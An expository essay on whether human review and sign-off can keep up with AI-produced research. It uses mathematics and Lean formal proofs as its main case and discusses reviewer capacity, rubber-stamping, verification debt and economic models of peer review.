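# Can human understanding keep up when AI produces research faster than people can verify it?

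## Producing, checking and understanding a research result

Specialists in every field rely on work they have not redone themselves. An author finds a result, referees read it, colleagues rework it and use it, and after some years it reaches students in a textbook. AI strains this arrangement because it speeds up some of these steps far more than others. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which AI systems frame a mathematical conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with hardly any human help. If such results arrive faster than people can understand them, it becomes unclear what a person's approval of them is worth. Some argue that approval must become a formality. Others reply that machines can do the checking, that understanding can catch up later, or that researchers should slow production down. These positions are easier to compare if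 we separate four things that are often all called "verifying" research.

Suppose a mathematician gives an AI system a conjecture and gets back a 100,000-line proof written in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether each logical step is valid, accepts every line. The AI system has produced the result by finding it and writing it down. The kernel has checked, or verified, the result by establishing that the formal statement holds. But nobody, including the mathematician, understands the result well enough to explain why the conjecture is true, criticise the argument or build on it. If a journal editor accepts the proof anyway, the editor has given sign-off, a person's formal approval of a result for publication or use.

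The mathematician Terence Tao spoke about proofs like this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* quotes him as saying "No one understands them", perhaps not even the people who typed in the prompts. Similar cases already exist. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay that grew out of the lecture, mentions dozens of AI-generated submissions to a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to vouch, and some submitters have said they are not qualified to do so.

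*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a short, "digested" version the same day that tied the argument to earlier work, and within weeks the result was part of the literature. In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a complete Lean proof. The release's records list them as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system reviewed them. Four weeks later people were still arguing over whether the formal version of one result, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, meant what it was supposed to mean. Lean can check that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but someone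 who knows the field still has to judge whether it is the statement the field asked about. Two cases from one company are thin evidence, and Kallel and El Louadi concede that the "agent-reviewed" label does not prove that no person ever read the statements. Still, mathematicians absorbed the May result even though the August results came with a much stronger mechanical check.

### Five stages, and which of them AI speeds up

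Tao divides problem solving more finely in his essay. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI tools will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and then asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. He starts with the crudest goal, to solve as many problems as possible, and adds a requirement each time the goal proves inadequate. The first goal alone would reward the wrong proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians with public email addresses regularly receive, so people must also verify solutions. A verified proof may still be one that nobody can explain, so it needs a write-up from which others can learn. A readable proof that nobody uses adds little to its field, so other mathematicians have to accept it and work it into their own research. The final step is what Tao calls canonicalisation, in which the field restates the result in its natural generality,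 gives it "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teaches it. The five stages are therefore generating, verifying, explaining, digesting and incorporating. In a broad sense, digestion covers everything after verification, meaning all the work that enables a research community to understand and teach a correct result.

AI has sped up generation and verification most. Tao cites the First Proof project, in which working mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. AI systems have also become better at translating ordinary proofs into languages such as Lean, where a kernel can check them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports a conversation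 in which Tao said that generating ideas costs "almost zero" and that the bottleneck is verifying and evaluating them. He also said that he still does the core of his own work with pen and paper, and that a paper like those he used to write would not come together much faster today. So AI has increased the supply of candidate results more than it has sped up individual mathematicians. Tao also warns that much of the public evidence on AI's mathematical ability has a reporting bias, since companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

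AI systems are uneven at explaining results. They write with near-perfect grammar and formatting, but in Tao's experience their proofs dwell on trivialities and hurry past the novel part. He also worries that a proof can be too smooth. Readers can tell where the author struggled from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and an AI system that removes these traces makes the text easy to read but hard to learn from.

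Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured logical compression, which is roughly how much shorter a proof becomes when a fact is proved once and reused. AI-written formal proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for mathlib, the large library that human mathematicians have built for Lean. The gap was narrower, 55% against 86%, when neither side used automated proof tools. Some of the remaining gap may come from comparing first drafts with a library that many people have tidied, and compression is only a proxy for readability. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and found that AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another in what they cite as they were to the human proofs. The AI and human proofs differed more often on propositions with more complex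 proofs, where readers most need help.

The last two stages have hardly changed. Tao allows that journals might use AI tools to filter out submissions with missing attributions or incoherent exposition, which would save experts' attention, but he does not believe the process can do without human referees. Canonicalisation needs broad agreement among people and is the slowest stage; Tao also thinks it is the most valuable. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that formal libraries maintained by AI agents grow faster than anyone can read them, and leaves open what it would mean for a community to *know* a result that none of its members has read.

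### The arithmetic of review

When AI produces results faster than people can check them, unchecked results pile up. Suppose ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week and a proper review takes ten hours, so together they can review 30 results a week. If an AI system raises the supply to 300 results a week, the reviewers can spend one hour on each, a tenth of the time it needs. They can instead keep spending ten hours on each, which adds 270 results to the backlog every week. After ten weeks, the backlog is 2,700 results, or 90 weeks of work. Or 270 results a week can go without a reviewer's approval. An institution that leaves those results unused gets no benefit from producing them, while one that uses them anyway takes on verification debt, a stock of results in use that nobody has adequately checked.

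Kallel and El Louadi give the general form. If *H* is the number of expert hours available in a period and *a* is the number of hours a competent audit takes, people can audit at most *H/a* results. This limit does not depend on *g*, the cost of generating a result. OpenAI reported computing costs below two thousand dollars a problem for its August results. If that figure fell to two dollars, the ten reviewers would still clear 30 a week. Only more expert hours or a smaller *a* would raise the limit. If a sound review took one hour instead of ten, the reviewers would keep up with all 300 results.

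Most of the disagreement about AI-produced research is about whether anything can bring *a* down that far and still leave a real review. Kallel and El Louadi think nothing can, at least for checking whether a formal statement means what it should, because that takes specialists, whose supply is fixed for years at a time. They assume the supply is fixed only during the transition, since more mathematicians are learning to read formal proofs.

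### When sign-off counts as a judgement

The value of a one-hour review depends on what sign-off is meant to achieve. European data-protection law already addresses this question for loans, benefits and job applications. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), says that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", so an organisation can't avoid the restriction just by having a clerk approve the output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that when an operator accepts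 an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

Philosophers encountered the same problem when studying autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person whose task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop without controlling the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight is effective only if the overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over their own actions and wants to do the job properly.

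For research results, these requirements come down to five conditions, among them information, skill and time. When making the decision, the reviewer needs access to whatever bears on the result, including its weak points. Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient, not perfect, knowledge, so the reviewer need not have followed every line. The reviewer also needs skill, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. The reviewer needs enough time because even a trained person can miss a flaw in ten minutes that they would catch in an afternoon. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists insufficient presentation time among the reasons overseers miss warning signs.

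The fourth condition is the power to refuse. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. The EDPS gives a British example from 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that marked about 40% of students below their teachers' predictions, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Even reviewers who can refuse may be penalized for it. If a manager counts results cleared per week, each rejection counts against the reviewer, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career.

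The last condition is answerability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Their example is a drunk driver, who may have lost control of the car by the time it crashed but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same reasoning, if a research director allots one hour to a ten-hour review and a flawed result gets through, the director may be more responsible than the reviewer.

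### A test for rubber-stamping

A reviewer might appear to meet all five conditions and still approve everything. Meaningful judgement therefore also requires that the reviewer's answer depend on the quality of the result. This requirement draws on what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A referee who relies on fluent prose and tidy typesetting makes a similar mistake, and AI-written mathematics has fluent prose whether or not the argument works.

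Their condition applies to whole systems of people and machines, and they accept that tracking comes in degrees. For a single reviewer it yields a simple comparison between two numbers, the chance that the reviewer approves a sound result and the chance that the same reviewer approves a flawed one. Rubber-stamping is sign-off that the reviewer would have given whether or not the result was sound, and in that case the two chances are equal. If *p* is the share of sound results among those that arrive, *s* the chance of approval for a sound result and *f* the chance for a flawed one, then

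$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 1,000 results arrive, 900 of them sound, and that a careful reviewer approves 95% of the sound results and 20% of the flawed ones, while a hurried reviewer approves 99% of the sound results and 95% of the flawed ones.

| Reviewer | Sound results approved | Flawed results approved | Share of approved results that are sound |
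|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 97.7% |
| Hurried | 891 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 90.4% |

Before any review, a reader could be 90% confident in a result picked at random. The careful reviewer's signature raises that to about 98%, while the hurried reviewer's leaves it at about 90%. The difference comes from the ratio *s/f*, which is 4.75 for the careful reviewer and 1.04 for the hurried one. If the one-hour reviews in the earlier example worked like the hurried reviewer's, about 30 of the 300 weekly results would be flawed, and 28 or 29 of those would be signed anyway. Experiments are needed to find out how close real reviewers come to that level under load, and how much automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself) contributes.

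A high approval rate does not by itself show rubber-stamping, since an excellent reviewer of excellent work also approves nearly everything. To learn *s* and *f*, someone has to know which results were flawed, for example by planting some flawed results.

The remedy for a poor ratio depends on its cause. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models that oversee other systems, separates sensitivity (how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound) from the criterion (how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting work). Under the theory's standard assumptions, a reviewer who had the careful reviewer's sensitivity but rejected only 1% of sound work, like the hurried reviewer, would still stop about 56% of flawed results. The hurried reviewer stops 5%, so reluctance to reject explains only part of the failure. More time and better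 information would improve sensitivity, while protection from the consequences of rejecting work would shift the criterion.

The test does not require understanding. An editor who runs Lean and rejects whatever its kernel rejects will do very well on invalid proofs without understanding any of them. But that result reflects the kernel's ability to detect errors, so it is fairer to test the editor on results the kernel has already accepted. These can still have other kinds of flaws, such as a formal statement that doesn't match the research question, and an editor who cannot recognise such flaws has *s* equal to *f*.

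Some plans would use early AI systems to speed up human understanding of AI safety and strategy before much stronger systems arrive. These plans succeed only if the people who decide, say, whether to release a more capable model understand the problem better, and producing more reports does not guarantee that. Safety research also lacks much of what helps with checking in mathematics. Few of its claims are theorems, so a proof checker usually can't verify them, and nobody knows what share of the results submitted for review are sound. If reviewers approve flawed results almost as often as sound ones (*s* close to *f*), the share of sound results among those they approve will be about the same as that unknown share, at a time when the soundness of AI systems' work may itself be in question. The same systems could also help with explanation, for instance by directing people to the few results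 that most deserve a ten-hour review. Such a plan would do better to count the results that a responsible person can explain and would have rejected if flawed than to count all the results its systems produce.

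## The argument that human sign-off becomes a rubber stamp

People who think human approval of AI-produced research must become a formality rarely write down every step of their reasoning. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) comes close. It holds that people ought to read critically everything AI systems contribute to research, that this is "hardly feasible in terms of time", and that people tend to confirm automated decisions instead of questioning them. Law and morality still leave responsibility with a person, but "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility". The full argument needs five premises:

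1. AI increases the output of research much faster than experts can increase the time they spend on it.
2. Checking a result properly takes expert time, and AI does not cut that time as fast as it raises output.
3. Institutions still require a person's signature before a result counts as published, approved or fit for use.
4. When results arrive faster than experts can check them, institutions do not turn the excess away. They ask people to sign it.
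5. Reviewers with less time per result are worse at telling flawed results from sound ones.

Conclusion: the signature comes with less and less checking behind it, until reviewers would give it whether or not the result was sound.

The argument assumes that output is growing faster than people's capacity to check it, which a rise in submissions alone can't establish. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that Springer Nature's rose more than 30%. Scientific publication grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) finds that the mathematics listing on the preprint server arXiv had 47,127 entries between January and August 2026, a third more than a year earlier and 11.9%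 more than the growth of other fields would predict. The paper's method can't show how much of this AI caused. The number of people submitting mathematics also rose, by 17%. If reviewing hours per submitter stayed the same, the time available per paper would have fallen by about 12%, far less than if papers had increased tenfold.

The premise about checking can hold even if software does much of the work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) predicts that software will check most AI-produced results. But a passing check certifies only the object the software examined, such as a formal proof, and no general procedure can decide whether that object matches the author's claim. Experts therefore still have to spend some time checking, and the premise holds only if that amount of time is large and shrinks slowly.

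Institutions still require human sign-off. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a pathologist must validate AI output before clinical use. arXiv holds human authors responsible and does not accept AI systems as authors.

It is less clear that institutions will sign off on whatever they receive. In late 2025, arXiv began refusing computer science surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, and over the following months it tightened its rules on who may submit. But a free preprint server loses little by refusing papers, while a company that earns money from each result it releases has more reason to find someone who will sign off.

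### How the checking thins out

The simplest mechanism is the division in the ten-reviewer example. Nee and colleagues point out that if reviewer capacity stays fixed while output rises *k*-fold, the average time per manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. Reviewers don't have to spread their attention evenly, so the average may not match the time spent on any one manuscript.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out how readers would behave if they checked papers only when it was worth the effort. Each author has a reputation, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Checking is worthwhile only when the reader is unsure, since a paper that is almost certainly wrong can be ignored and one that is almost certainly right can be trusted. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct result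 and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 0.1, readers check every author whose papers are right between 10% and 95% of the time. If it rises to 0.6, they check only those between 60% and 70%, and at two-thirds they check no one.

In Kuhle's model, as papers become easier to write, checking them becomes harder because more papers compete for the same attention. The number of checked papers stays constant while the total grows, so the share that readers check tends to zero. Kuhle also applies the model to journals, which would reject unknown authors without review and accept established ones with little scrutiny. On this account, sign-off weakens unevenly: a few papers get a full review, while a growing number by well-known authors are approved because of the name. In one experiment Kuhle cites, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when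 it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65% when it listed only the junior one.

AI also makes manuscripts harder to screen. A coherent manuscript used to take a lot of work to prepare, so it was weak evidence of effort, and AI removes most of that work. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that more sophisticated writing was associated with lower publication success among manuscripts written with a language model's help, but with higher success among human-written ones. Editors who still use polish to decide which papers deserve a careful referee may therefore choose the wrong ones.

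### A model in which reviewers withdraw

Achim builds a model of peer review around this loss of information. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor doesn't. Each researcher chooses a project's scope, meaning how much it attempts, which the editor can see. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope. Reviewers volunteer their time and decide how much to offer before they know which submission they will get.

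A project's scope helps the editor tell strong researchers from weak ones because ambitious projects take weak researchers more effort than they are worth. Suppose the deeper review that comes with an ambitious project is worth 3 units of effort to a weak researcher, and expanding a modest project to that size takes 5. The researcher stays with the modest project. If AI reduces the effort of expansion to 2, the researcher gains by imitating the ambitious projects. The editor can demand still broader projects until expansion takes 3 again, but reviewers then have more to read. Or the editor can move scrutiny from strong work to weak work until the difference in review is worth no more than 2. Achim proves that keeping the original difference, while still verifying anything of value in the ambitious projects, eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget can supply.

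Either response lowers what an hour of reviewing achieves, and Achim's reviewers care about exactly that. They offer time up to the point where

$$C'(T) = \phi\,\frac{V}{T}$$

Here *T* is total reviewer time, *V* is the scientific value that review establishes ("verified knowledge"), $C'(T)$ is the burden on reviewers of one more hour, and $\phi$ is the weight they place on contributing. AI lowers the *V* that an editor can get from a given *T* but leaves the burden of an hour unchanged. Reviewers therefore offer less time, which lowers *V* again. If the total burden of reviewing rises with the square of time, and 1% more reviewer time would yield 0.5% more verified knowledge, the drop in reviewer time makes the original loss of *V* a third larger.

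The model predicts that beyond some level of technology, reviewer time and verified knowledge stop rising, and under additional conditions both keep falling. The decline can level off if the editor gives up distinguishing strong researchers from weak ones. When the editor can observe quality directly, easier production never reduces reviewer time or verified knowledge, so the bottleneck in this model comes from the editor's ignorance of quality.

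The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that AI doesn't reduce the time a review takes or how burdensome each hour is for the reviewer, and that reviewers respond to expected scientific impact. The assumption about impact fits some surveys and experiments but leaves out pay and reciprocity. Achim doesn't estimate when the threshold will be reached or test the model on data. He also notes that total welfare may rise even as verified knowledge falls, because research becomes easier to produce.

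The model also supports less of the rubber-stamp argument than the paper's title suggests. The number of researchers is fixed, so the decline is not caused by a flood of papers. Every reviewer reads as deeply as the editor asked, so nobody signs off without checking. Achim does give a reason to doubt that expert attention will grow to meet demand, and a reason it might shrink.

### Illusions of understanding

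Reviewers can also fail when they have plenty of time. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes illusions in which people believe they understand more than they do. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand an explanation more deeply than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe an AI tool has no standpoint, although it takes one from its training data and developers.

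The illusion of explanatory depth matters most for sign-off. A referee who reads a fluent AI-written account of a proof may sincerely believe they followed the argument, so an institution can't detect this kind of rubber-stamping by asking reviewers whether they checked. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more under heavy workloads and as tasks became harder, and the rubber-stamp argument predicts both conditions for reviewers. But their article is a perspective that collects other people's experiments and scientists' proposals for using AI. It doesn't measure how often reviewers fall for the illusion.

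*The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes one way the illusion might form. A researcher gives an AI system a tentative premise, the system elaborates on it, and the researcher puts the elaboration into the next prompt as though it were established. Confidence grows with each round while the evidence stays the same. The paper also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, though this association doesn't show which causes which.

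### How debt builds up, and how skill runs down

A careless signature does limited harm if nobody uses the result. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) write that researchers can treat an unchecked idea as provisional without creating verification debt. The debt begins when someone carries the idea into a later claim or decision, for example by designing an experiment around it.

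From then on the debt compounds. If a conclusion depends on ten earlier results, each 95% likely to be sound, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. A reviewer who sees only the final step may take all ten as settled. Celik and Al-Hashimi add that authors who leave debt unresolved pass it on to referees, who have less time and context. Nee and colleagues make a similar point about what they call "credibility debt": an unchecked list of citations can take up hours of its readers' time to save its producer minutes.

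Mathematics already offers large-scale examples. OpenAI released a 166-page claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. A month later, while mathematicians were still examining it, the company released more than 700 other AI-generated manuscripts, some of which it has since revised or withdrawn. A claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis followed, in some 17 million lines of Lean. Independent researchers reported that it compiles within hours, but they expect that understanding it may take years. Until mathematicians have judged whether the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, anything they build on the result adds to the backlog of unverified work.

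Reviewers could pay off debt later if their skill held up. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it may not, because people acquire the expertise to check work by doing it. They call the problem the "missing junior loop". In their model the stock of expertise *S* changes over time as

$$\dot{S} = \delta\,T_e^{\gamma}\,(T_m + \sigma T_{sim})^{1-\gamma} - d\,S$$

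where $T_e$ is time in formal education, $T_m$ is time spent on routine work and $T_{sim}$ is deliberate practice, such as working through simulated cases. The constant $\sigma$ measures how realistic that practice is, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ govern how learning accumulates, and *d* is the rate at which expertise fades. Education multiplies practice in this formula, so it can't replace it. If AI takes over all the routine work and nobody arranges deliberate practice, the first term is zero however long people study, and with *d* at 5% a year expertise halves in about 14 years. Real firms are unlikely to go that far. Employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen, which fits the mechanism, but a fall in hiring doesn't show that tomorrow's reviewers will be less skilled.

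### The economics of scarce verification

Catalini and colleagues put this loss of skill inside a larger argument, which Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, summarises for the MIT Sloan School of Management. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the output is

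$$c_H = w\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where *w* is the expert's wage, $t_{fb}$ is how long it takes for the truth about the output to come out, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some errors in milliseconds, while an investment may take years to prove itself. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but it also raises the wage. If the wage rises faster than the time saved, better experts make checking more expensive.

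Suppose an AI agent can do a job for $5 that would cost $500 in human time, and a proper check costs $400. If the firm will pay at most $100 for checking, it can do the job by hand, drop it, or use the agent's output unchecked. Using it unchecked is the most profitable choice as long as the firm's own expected losses from errors stay small, and some of the losses may fall on customers or others who rely on the work. Catalini and colleagues call such tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect firms to settle on a "sandwich", in which people say what they want, machines do it, and a small, overloaded group of experts vouches for the outcome. If the firm also needs a signature, the experts who give it would be approving work they haven't properly checked, as the rubber-stamp argument describes.

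Catalini and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it will widen depends partly on how they set up their model. In the model, automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, while human time and experience limit unaided checking. They also count any check that a machine can measure, such as a unit test, as execution instead of verification. Under that definition, verification is always whatever machines can't yet do, so it will look scarce no matter how many checks engineers automate. The model explains why firms would use unchecked work when checking is expensive, but only evidence can show whether checking will stay expensive. Catalini and colleagues hope that better monitoring tools and simulated practice will bring its cost down.

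### Objections

One reply is that review was always partial. Referees often disagree, and no field checks every result it uses. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists' understanding is rarely if ever complete and that most scientists believe they understand more than they do. If human sign-off never certified a full check, AI can't take that assurance away. Celik and Al-Hashimi concede that trying to verify everything would halt research, and ask only that someone examine the claims on which the next important decision depends. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on Shiffrin and colleagues, argues that careful thinking and expertise can prevent some illusions, and that handing the thinking to a language model makes these more likely.

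The objection is right that referees never verified everything, but it doesn't refute the claim that signatures are becoming less informative. Referees who check only part of a paper have also relied on the author's track record, and Kuhle's model treats an author's reputation as a fixed number. If established authors start publishing AI-written work that nobody checks, the reputations they earned earlier may stop predicting whether their new papers are right.

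Institutions could also recruit more reviewers. Catalini and colleagues answer that extra hours don't supply expertise, which people build up over years. But their formula for checking capacity is more optimistic. It multiplies experience by time, so ten hours from a novice with a tenth of an expert's experience would equal one hour from the expert. That may be about right for rerunning code, but it is probably too generous for finding a subtle error in a specialist proof, which a novice may never see.

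Money might help as well. In Achim's model, submission fees that rise with a project's scope can restore the outcome the editor would reach if quality were observable, at least with two types of researcher and low enough production costs. With a market in reviewer time, cheaper research would raise total surplus. But Achim points out that paying by the hour or by the report rewards neither care nor thoroughness. Evidence on the supply of reviewers is mixed. In one large submission system, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so the number accepted hardly changed, which looks more like a flat supply than a shrinking one.

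The most damaging objection, if it is right, is that tools speed up checking too. In Kuhle's model, if writing takes a tenth of the effort it did before and checking takes a fifth, readers still check a narrower range of authors. If checking takes a twentieth, the range widens, and readers start checking famous authors and reading unknown ones again. The rubber-stamp argument therefore needs evidence that checking will improve more slowly than production, not just that checking is slow today.

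Several authors think AI's ability to verify research is improving more slowly than its ability to produce it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) surveys work on each stage of research and finds AI systems better at producing results than at verifying them. Automated reviews can be coherent and consistent but miss decisive flaws in method or give inflated scores. AI checkers may also make the same mistakes as the systems that produced the work. Kuhle considers an AI summary that reports the majority view of a large literature in which carefully written papers are right 80% of the time. The summary is reliable until 37.5% of the papers repeat one AI system's answer. Beyond that point, the summary is wrong whenever that system is wrong. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with the system, the threshold drops to about 17%.

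How well checking keeps up probably differs by field and by kind of flaw. Nee and colleagues divide the checking of computational physics into layers. Automation is strongest at checking equations, units and code syntax, and is often useful for numerical accuracy. Checking whether a result respects physical limits, whether it is new and whether a rival explanation fits the data still depends heavily on expert judgement. Output could therefore outrun checking in one part of a paper while machines keep up easily in another. It is still an open question whether checking a result generally takes less effort than finding it.

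The models mostly assume that less time makes reviewers worse at telling flawed work from sound. In the main version of Kuhle's model, a completed check is perfect, and in Achim's, deeper review always establishes more. An experiment could test the assumption by planting flawed results among sound ones and giving reviewers ten hours, two hours or half an hour for each. If reviewers catch nearly as many flaws in two hours as in ten, they could handle five times as many results with little loss in the reliability of their sign-off. If they catch almost none in two hours, a much smaller rise in output than AI companies now promise would be enough to make their sign-off meaningless.

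## The case for letting machines do the checking

If reviewers can't keep pace with machines, one answer is to have machines do the reviewing. The software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus argues that review works only when the reviewer and the author work at similar speeds. A competent developer writes a few hundred lines of careful code a day, which a colleague can read, but a language model generates that much in seconds. An AI system can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. Monperrus expects human reviewers under this load to cut corners until the checking is only for show, much as the rubber-stamp argument predicts. But that argument assumes institutions will keep requiring a person's signature, and Monperrus would drop that requirement. He thinks the only stable arrangement is for AI to do both the writing and the reviewing.

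This is a reason to want automatic checking, but it doesn't show that automatic checks are reliable. A language model that reviews another model's work may share its blind spots. Monperrus's argument is much stronger where the checker's reliability doesn't depend on AI, as with proof assistants in mathematics. He doesn't mention proof assistants, but their advocates offer a way to certify that a result is correct, at machine speed, whoever or whatever wrote it and whether or not anybody understands it.

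### Proofs too long for referees

Long before language models existed, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations and had a computer check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can follow them from beginning to end, and that this one was not. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof, because it required relying partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly.

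The Kepler conjecture holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and then said they were "99%" sure it was correct. Few papers will ever get that much expert time, and the referees still couldn't certify the whole proof.

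Hales decided to have a computer check it instead. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says it took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. Formal checking of this kind answers part of Tymoczko's objection. People still have to trust a computer, but they can trust a small general-purpose checker that has processed thousands of other proofs instead of a large program written for a single theorem. Georges Gonthier had formalised the four-colour theorem by about 2005.

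A later project showed that the people doing the formalising needn't fully understand the proof either. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze still had small doubts about a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen, and he asked Lean's users to check it. Johan Commelin led the team that verified it, with only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it, with Lean as their guide.

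For most of this period, formal checking was too slow to help with a flood of results. Hales thinks that changed in 2026, when autoformalisation became practical. In autoformalisation, an AI system reads an ordinary proof and writes the formal one. In March the company Math Inc. formalised the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Flyspeck had taken more than 11 years. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

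### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants such as Lean rely on a correspondence between logic and programming. Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers or pieces of text, and reject a program that declares one type but returns another. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is a program that returns a value of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program returns the type it declares, which a computer can do mechanically.

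Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Someone writes the formal statement. For all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* is even and *b* is even, then *a* + *b* is even. Lean also needs a definition of "even", namely that *n* is even when some whole number *k* satisfies *n* = *k* + *k*.
2. A person or an AI system supplies a proof. Here it is a program that takes *a* with its half *k* and *b* with its half *m*. It returns *k* + *m*, along with a derivation of *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).
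3. The kernel checks every step of the derivation against a fixed set of logical rules. If the program returned *k* × *m* as the half, no valid derivation could exist, since for *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 the supposed half would be 2 and the sum is 6. The kernel would reject anything offered in its place.
4. On request, Lean lists the axioms on which the finished proof depends.

People rarely write these programs by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof and build the program for them. MIT lecture notes describe tactics, automation and AI-generated code alike as "untrusted search", because the kernel checks only their output. An AI system's wrong guesses do no harm as long as the kernel rejects them, so it matters little who wrote a formal proof.

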